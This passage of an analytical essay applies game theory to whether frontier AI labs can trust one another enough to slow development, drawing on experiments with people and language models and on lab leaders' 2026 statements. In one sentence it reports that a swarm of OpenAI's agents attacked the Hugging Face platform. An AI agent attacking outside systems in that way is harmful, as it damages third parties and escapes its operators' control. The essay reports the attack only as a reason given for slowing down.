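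Whether a pact is worth joining can depend on whether labs expect an outsider to catch up in three months or eight. Suppose that labs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, that they check on one another every month, and that cooperation ends when the outsider catches up. If they don't know the date but expect it in three months on average, the discount factor is two thirds and a lab with one rival needs 33% trust. If they expect it in eight months, the lab needs only 8%. In a five-lab pact that one defector can ruin, a lab needs 76% trust in each rival in the first case and 53% in the second.

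Using up a lead also has a downside for people outside the labs. UK AISI (2026) describes closed models' lead in cybersecurity as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest systems before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. If the leaders waited until open-weight models caught up, defenders would have no such time to prepare for the next advance, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

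### The objection that a pact needs China

Even if the leading American labs trusted one another completely, a Chinese lab three months behind could catch up during a three-month pause, and the Americans would then have to resume or fall behind. If they could see that moment coming, each might want to resume just before the others, and the pact could unravel backward from the end, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. On this view, a pact among American labs is unstable without China.

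Much evidence supports the premise that others would carry on. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the US and China were still racing while voicing concern about the risks. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. Martin thinks an indefinite pause is therefore impractical, but that slower progress might still allow time to get the safeguards right.

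The objection is much weaker against a slowdown of limited length. A few extra months could be valuable if labs used them well, and an outsider that only reaches the level where the leaders stopped has not created any danger that the leaders avoided by stopping. Whether cooperation unravels also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, labs can cooperate through the last round because none of them gains by racing against cooperators. The prospect of Chinese competition would break up such a pact early only if it changed the members' payoffs or made them doubt one another.

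The US could also try to lengthen the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). But measures that protect a pact may look to China like an attempt to win the race and make it less willing to join, a problem known as the security dilemma.

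If Chinese labs rely on distillation, they will slow down when American labs do, and the American lead will last longer than its length in months suggests. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American labs had strengthened their defences. This suggests that Moonshot can make progress without much distillation, although some may have got past the defences. It would be risky to plan a pact that assumes Chinese progress would stall.

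Adding Chinese labs to a pact among American ones would raise the trust needed in each rival, but by much less if the Chinese government could answer for all its labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If a single defector could ruin the pact, adding ten Chinese labs to three American ones would raise the trust needed in each rival from 71% to 94%. If the Chinese government could answer for all ten, China would count as one extra player, and the figure would be 79%. The Americans would then be relying on Beijing's power to enforce the pact as well as on its intentions.

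Some of the outsiders are American. Amazon is only about three months behind Moonshot by Raschka's measure, and US law could cover it without any agreement with China. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's current voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models does not cover open ones.

A pact could also include an escape clause that let every member speed up once an outsider was no more than, say, two months behind. This would limit what a member could lose to outsiders by cooperating, so labs would need less persuading to join. But the members would have to agree beforehand on how to measure that gap. Current estimates range from three to ten months, so a lab looking for an excuse to race could probably find one by choosing a different measure.

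## Experiments with people and language models

The trust thresholds derived so far assume that players know their payoffs and weigh them correctly. Experiments can test whether people do. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, closely resembles the labs' problem because participants acted as companies in a technology race.

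### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random for a race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

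Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk, because a winner, but not a loser, could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

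Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing that people were not behaving as predicted. Players in this condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but 69% of this group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between risk levels are no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other personal traits.

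The study's main findings come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards. In the clearest one, a player in a level race who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the figure is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

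The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and only in the regression that includes a player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead was estimated to go with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

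Players who fell behind also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Choosing it earned 1.4 more points in the round, whatever the opponent did, and only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. Anyone who expected to lose could therefore take the extra points with little risk of a setback. A lab that falls behind in a real race isn't exempt from disaster.

### Reading the race as evidence about trust

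Each round on its own is a deadlock (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6), but the setback changes the game over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

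A player who always chooses Unsafe against an opponent who always chooses Safe can expect 121.6 points, again multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback, while the opponent gets 5.4. If players could use only these two strategies, the three versions of the race would be the following games.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No level of trust is enough |
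| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, which the experiment did not test.

Raising the risk from 60% to 90% cuts the trust threshold from 68% to 3%, yet people did not play any more safely. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it seems, because players were not limited to two strategies. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this has a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. So even a player who was certain that the opponent would not choose Unsafe first had reason to choose it once, unless the opponent would retaliate.

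Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these four strategies, the only symmetric equilibria at 10% and 60% involve always playing Unsafe. At 90%, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so both play Safe throughout.

People's choices changed much less sharply than this implies. The researchers also built a model in which players tend to copy others who earn more. At its standard setting, the model predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time when the risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. It fits the data best when players respond only weakly to differences in earnings. At that setting, a player comparing their own strategy with one that earns 50 points more has a 62% chance of switching, compared with 50% if they ignored the difference.

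The experiment provides little evidence about how much trust people need, because it did not measure trust. The researchers asked players what they had expected of their competitor only afterwards, in a free-text question. A player who chose Unsafe after the opponent did may have lost trust in the opponent, but may also have wanted to retaliate or catch up. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the race leaves out the shared danger that could make a lab want to stop if its rival did.

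This evidence better supports the narrower claim that when one player stops showing restraint, others often do the same. If labs behave similarly, one lab's decision to cut its safety tests could lead others to cut theirs, even if they are not especially inclined to take risks.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by a team that includes Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models in the two-player race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4 nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. For people, it was 56%.

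The models also responded to risk in different ways. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe over the whole race, with the human figures for comparison.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Change from 10% to 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21 points |
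| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −8 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1 point |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2 points |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%.

GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average but did not play like a person. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. People also varied far more from one another. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three.

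GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. These differences can't be attributed to group size alone, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe more often when it was in last place (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but position made little difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choices.

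It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but they did not take the same test.

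*GT-HarmBench* directly compares types of game, using one-off choices in 1,535 realistic stories. On average, 15 language models reached the best joint outcome in 57% of stag hunts, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of games of chicken. Theory also predicts more cooperation in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, but individual models varied widely, with scores from 2% to 98% in prisoner's dilemmas. Five models did better in prisoner's dilemmas than in stag hunts, including GPT-5.2, which scored 59% in prisoner's dilemmas and 31% in stag hunts.

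The models seem to respond to the story at least as much as to the payoffs. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

### Stag hunts with and without messages

Laboratory experiments with simpler games give better evidence on trust. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested a stag hunt in which two cooperators got 1,000 points each and a lone cooperator got nothing. A defector got 800 whatever the other player did, so the trust threshold was 80%.

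In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), no pairs cooperated without messages in the second half of the sessions. When one player could send a message first, 53% of pairs cooperated, and when both could, 90% did. Practice did not help pairs with no messages or only one-way messages. Between the first and second halves, cooperation fell from 10% of pairs to none without messages, and from 65% to 53% with one-way messages.

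Aumann's objection to promises does not apply to this game, because a defector gains nothing from the other player's cooperation. The Barcelona experiment described earlier is more relevant to labs because the objection does apply there. The 1998 paper is an earlier account of that experiment and covers all three stag hunts that the students played.

| Trust threshold | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, one-way messages |
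|---|---|---|
| 67% | 21% | 84% |
| 86% | 13% | 88% |
| 88% | 17% | 86% |

With messages, students cooperated about equally often at all three thresholds. This makes sense because senders who promised to cooperate did so 94% of the time, which made trusting them the right choice even at the 88% threshold.

When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, only 57% of those who promised to cooperate had done so, too few to justify trust at any of the three thresholds. Two of the six groups cooperated almost every time, two soon stopped cooperating almost completely, and the other two were still mixed after ten rounds. All six faced the same rules, so neither the payoffs nor the chance to communicate determined the outcome.

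Risk dominance did not reliably predict what the students at Brown University chose when they could not send messages. Dal Bó and colleagues added data from eight earlier experiments and found that risk dominance still left much of the variation unexplained. All these games had two players, and the minimum-effort experiments suggest that larger groups would do worse.

### Does cooperation in repeated dilemmas track the trust threshold?

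Dal Bó and Fréchette provide the most direct test, using pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. The data cover 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and the probability of another round. Each participant played several repeated games, so they could learn from experience. The trust threshold is the one derived earlier for repeated play, where a player chooses between permanent retaliation and always defecting.

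By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. When the threshold was below one half, 56% cooperated, compared with 16% in all the other games.

The next table covers the eight versions in which the chance of another round was at least 80%. The thresholds come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula.

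| Chance of another round | Trust threshold | Cooperated in the first round of the seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 87% |
| 87.5% | 5% | 86% |
| 95% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 11% | 70% |
| 90% | 22% | 30% |
| 80% | 23% | 44% |
| 87.5% (two versions) | 29% and 35% | 30% to 35% |

Cooperation clearly falls as the threshold rises, but it falls at much lower thresholds than risk dominance would suggest. All eight thresholds are below one half, yet most people defected in four of the eight versions. Some of those who defected were probably too cautious. In the version with a threshold of 22%, 30% of players cooperated in the first round. If those players kept cooperating until someone defected against them, the others would have done slightly better on average by cooperating too.

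By the fifteenth game, the trust threshold clearly affected cooperation only when it was below 50%. In that range, each 10-point drop in the threshold was associated with about 11 points more cooperation. Above it, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even when cooperation could have been an equilibrium. Reducing the trust a lab needs from 90% to 60% might therefore increase cooperation only a little, while reducing it from 40% to 10% could increase it a lot.

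People also needed practice before the prospect of future rounds made much difference to how often they cooperated. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how first-round cooperation changes when the chance of another round rises from 10.5% to 89.5%. It increases only from 49% to 62% in the first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

### From participants to firms

The amount of cooperation in these experiments is a poor guide to how much to expect from labs. In the AI race experiment, people could earn a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session, and they never learned who their opponent was. Labs have billions of dollars at stake, take advice from lawyers and economists, and will meet the same rivals again. They can also talk to each other, unlike the players in the experiment. Some of these differences favour cooperation, but a larger prize makes cheating more tempting.

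Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to AI labs, especially when many experiments agree. Dal Bó and Fréchette's results come from several research groups that used different instructions and payoffs. Company managers would probably pay some attention to what they would lose by cooperating alone, as the players in these experiments did. The findings on messages are less certain because they come from fewer studies and because players in Clark and colleagues' experiment often broke their promises. The role of falling behind in the AI race needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

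Inexperience may be a bigger problem for labs than for students. A student who misjudges the first game can do better in the next fourteen, but labs may get only one race to superintelligence. Their managers' experience of ordinary competition should help, but they have never seen how a race like this one ends, so they may respond to the prospect of retaliation more like people playing their first game than their fifteenth.

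The experimenters also told participants the exact payoffs, whereas labs have to guess theirs and may disagree about them. So these results can show how people behave in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but not which game the labs are playing.

Language models are the least convincing stand-ins for firms. *Humans Are More Diverse* added a sentence to the models' prompt that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A model's choices in such a race therefore reveal more about its instructions than about how a company would act, though they would matter in their own right if a lab let a model make such decisions.

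## What lab leaders and staff say they would do

Which game the labs are in depends on their payoffs, which only they know. But their leaders and staff said a lot about slowing down during 2026, and some of it is evidence about what they would gain or lose.

### Which statements tell the games apart

Most of what labs say about a slowdown fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, which differ only in whether R or T is greater. A statement helps distinguish them only if it is about what a lab would do if its rivals were certain to slow down.

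| Statement | What it implies, if sincere | Games it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| We would all be better off slowing down together | R > P | Deadlock |
| We would slow down if the law made everyone do so | R > P | Deadlock |
| We won't slow down alone | P > S | Harmony, chicken |
| We would slow down if we knew the others would | R > T | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken |
| We will slow down whatever the others do | R > T and S > P | All except harmony |

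Small changes in wording can change which payoffs a lab leader is comparing. A leader who would welcome every lab slowing down is comparing R (all labs slow down) with P (none do), while one who would slow down after learning that the others had done so is comparing R with T (the payoff for racing while the others slow down). An interviewer who asks about "a pause that everyone joins" will usually get an answer about R and P, which is the easier question.

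A lab that honestly says it would slow down if the others did may still have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Labs meet repeatedly, so such a lab could slow down because it fears retaliation, and it might still cheat if it thought the race was about to end.

A lab that says it would cooperate may not be sincere. Aumann's argument about cheap talk implies that even a lab that intends to race wants careful rivals, so it has a reason to sound cooperative. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to have stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If 90% of stag hunt labs and 60% of prisoner's dilemma labs would say they'd slow down along with the others, hearing a lab say so raises the observer's estimate of the chance that it has stag hunt payoffs from 50% to 60%. If both kinds would say it equally often, the estimate stays at 50%.

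### Davos in January

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Taken at face value, his answer means that R is greater than T for Google DeepMind, even when cooperating means a full pause.

Hassabis's answer is limited evidence of what he would do, because supporting a pause is not quite the same as carrying one out when a rival has paused. The question also assumed certainty that other labs would pause, which no lab will ever have. His answer is therefore some evidence about his payoffs, but not about how much he trusts other labs.

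Amodei spoke more directly about trust at the same meeting. He said he would prefer a slower timeline, but that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, the timeline would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

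This is the clearest case of one lab leader saying he trusts another. It suggests that he has high trust in Google DeepMind and low trust in China, and that R is above P for a slowdown between the two companies. But it doesn't cover OpenAI, xAI or Meta, and a larger pact would depend most on its least trusted member.

### The employees' statement in July

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes competitive pressure against slowing down alone, which amounts to claiming that P is greater than S. The signatories also thought that society "may need the option to buy time", which suggests that R could come to exceed P, though they did not say it already had. They did not say what a company would do if its rivals slowed down.

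Leaders as well as staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The number of signatures grew from 1,171 in one version to 1,386 in another.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the labs must coordinate to survive. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, wrote that pushing ahead is by default "in the interest of individual corporations and countries". Jain's comment seems to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which pushing ahead is the dominant choice, but it fits a stag hunt equally well if "by default" only means "as long as the others are racing".

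John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That reason makes most sense in a stag hunt, because common knowledge can start cooperation there but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

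The pacing tools that the petition requested could be for checking on rivals or for punishing them. The two suggest different games, because checking could be enough for labs with stag hunt payoffs to cooperate, but labs with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would also have to fear a penalty or retaliation.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during the summer. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

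This implies that R is well above P. Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On this view, a lab would lose its advantage mainly if it slowed down alone. But that could also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, since it leaves open whether a lab would gain even more by continuing at full speed while the others slowed down.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei comes closer to comparing R with T. He writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He was discussing a speed limit agreed between countries, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles. If holding back gives up little, then T is not far above R, and even a modest risk of disaster could make R greater than T. If T − R is small, a light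 penalty would also be enough to deter cheating.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk had already said he agreed. Martin counts Google among the companies whose leaders endorsed the call within 24 hours, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) names Hassabis. This general agreement shows only that none of these leaders wants to be seen as preferring an open race. If they mean it, their agreement rules out a deadlock.

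Altman's reply on outside evaluators was more specific. He called Anthropic's commitment to them a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". Anthropic had committed first and in public, so OpenAI did not have to guess what its rival would do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a lab that knows its rival will accept evaluators does better by refusing them itself. Altman instead promised to match Anthropic, as a lab with stag hunt payoffs would.

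That is evidence about one step that required little sacrifice, not about a slowdown. Refusing would also have looked bad in a week when the whole industry was under scrutiny, so OpenAI may have had a reason to agree regardless of its view of safety.

Amodei and Altman differed over how much they needed government help. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support, and he called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment. Altman said he would welcome federal standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Altman may trust his rivals more than Amodei does, or he may equally have been thinking of precautions that OpenAI can take on its own.

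Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official interviewed by ABC News, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and without a crash. If customers and investors did this, a lab that sped ahead and had an accident would lose business. That would lower the temptation payoff, T, so cooperation would depend less on what labs say they would do.

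### The proposals of November

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November proposing five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists among the details a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

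This is a request for an enforcer, which a lab could make in either game. In the running prisoner's dilemma, an effective law raises each lab's payoff from the 1 it gets in a race to the 3 it gets when all cooperate. In the stag hunt with T = 2, a law raises the payoffs of two labs that distrust each other by the same amount. A lab would have little use for the law only if it were in a stag hunt and had plenty of trust in its rivals, since it would then expect to get 3 anyway. So the November proposals suggest that Anthropic either faces a prisoner's dilemma or has too little trust in at least one rival.

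The change from September is more telling, because by asking for a power to stop training runs, Amodei seems to have conceded that reports from embedded evaluators might not be enough. The evaluators can report violations but not punish them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and can't retaliate in time. It is much weaker in a stag hunt, where a credible report that rivals are holding back gives a lab enough reason to hold back too.

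*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's pledge that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Anthropic wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a lab would lose by going first. Anthropic's own wait could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

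Häggström finds the pledge hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei said in September could make a large difference. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab could continue its research with older models while it waited.

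So by Amodei's own reasoning, Anthropic's voluntary step gets it only a small part of the benefit, as either model predicts for a lab that can't count on its rivals. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports him explaining that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has accepted a delay of about that length to its next training run. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) says the run will start in January at the earliest.

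In November, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Neither claim fits either game. If a pause is undesirable even when everyone in the industry joins it, the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) is below the payoff from mutual defection (P) for a pause, though he clearly thinks R is above P for a slowdown. Hassabis's answer at Davos suggests the opposite about a pause, so the two may agree about a slowdown but face different games over a pause.

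Amodei also writes, in brackets, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not make stopping conditional on what rivals do. In the models of shared danger, a lab that is sure its rival will race has no reason to stop, so a lab that would stop anyway must care about not being the one to cause the disaster. That is possible, but the promise depends on a future change of belief that no outsider could check.

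Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" is also a claim about payoffs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Suppose that in the running prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 1.5 in recruits if it is the only one to adopt a practice and loses 2.5 if it is the only one without it. S then rises from 0 to 1.5 and T falls from 5 to 2.5, so adopting the practice is dominant and requires no trust. Recruiting gains could well be enough to get labs to publish test results, but it is harder to believe they could make up for months of delay.

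OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. According to 爱范儿, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to jointly set safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it exceeds human intelligence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that they also want labs to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. This implies that OpenAI, too, ranks R above P. Altman and Brockman don't say in either account what OpenAI would do if its rivals were already holding back.

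An enforcer may not arrive in time. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Until a law is in place, the labs can rely only on inspection, retaliation and trust.

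Lab leaders have said little about trust in one another since Davos. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, concluded that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are building in an unregulated race, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026). But the columnists inferred this from the companies' demand for rules. A lab could trust its rivals' intentions completely and still want rules, for example because it feared newcomers would not hold back.

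### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", AIAIAI.FYI reports. On this reading, the labs want rules that would protect them from competitors. R is still greater than P, but the gain comes from keeping newcomers out rather than from preventing a disaster. Political Wire raises the same possibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down, and was about to sell shares to the public.

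Some details of the plan don't fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also argued that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted shelter would probably ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits.

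As worded, the wait in Anthropic's pledge also applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a lab that was catching up would not have to wait. A law with the same wording would tend to shrink Anthropic's lead. On the other hand, a rich company can more easily afford audits and risk assessments, and a leading lab can ask for demanding terms that it doesn't expect Congress to pass.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Labs would need to talk to one another whether they wanted to make AI safer or to spend less on competing. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race costing billions may no longer be a good sales pitch. If the labs' motive is to save money, they resemble firms fixing prices, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

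Others see these statements as publicity. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, arguing that a company that warns of its product's dangers is also advertising its power. If so, we can learn almost nothing about payoffs from the statements, because a lab would make them whichever game it was playing.

The September essay brought publicity, but it also carried a financial risk. Martin notes that AI stocks fell that week, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. A statement that might lower a company's own valuation is better evidence than one that carries no such risk. But the damage to Anthropic can't have been severe, since 爱范儿 describes its November share sale as a record. Karpf had already complained that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

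China's reaction matters most for any agreement beyond the American labs. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported on 14 September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's words give this suspicion some support, because he wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

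If Chinese leaders expect the US to race once it has a large enough lead, they have little reason to hold back. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that such measures work only if countries adopt them internationally. Amodei's September plan allows for this distrust by ranking possible agreements from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release is next, and the hardest is a speed limit on self-improving AI. A country that kept to a ban on AI-made biological weapons would lose very little if the other side broke it, so that agreement could begin with much less trust than a speed limit would need.

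## What the labs have done

A lab loses little by calling for a slowdown, but it can lose a lot by holding back a model or moving researchers to other work. The labs' actions should therefore reveal more about their payoffs than their leaders' statements do, if the games predict different behaviour.

| Game | Does a lab hold back alone? | When a rival becomes more or less careful | When it learns more about its rivals | After a joint call to slow down |
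|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | No | It races either way | No change | It keeps racing |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | Only briefly, to invite cooperation | It copies its rival, after a delay | It is more careful if cheating becomes easier to detect | It slows down if it can detect and answer cheating |
| Stag hunt | No, unless it expects others to follow | It copies its rival | It slows down if its trust rises above the threshold and races if it falls below | It slows down if it believes the others |
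| Deadlock | No | It races either way | No change | It keeps racing |
| Harmony | Yes | It is careful either way | No change | It is as careful as before |

A lab that keeps racing after a joint call to slow down could be in any of the first four games. Suppose an observer gives a 25% chance each to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, a stag hunt with too little trust and a stag hunt with enough. If the labs then race, the observer can rule out only the last, and the chance of each of the others rises to a third. More trust would help only if the game is the stag hunt with too little trust.

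Several models predict that labs will race, so racing is weak evidence for any one of them. Economists call this an identification problem. Cases where a lab held back, or made its caution depend on what its rivals did, are more useful evidence.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a policy on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. All three policies take rivals into account.

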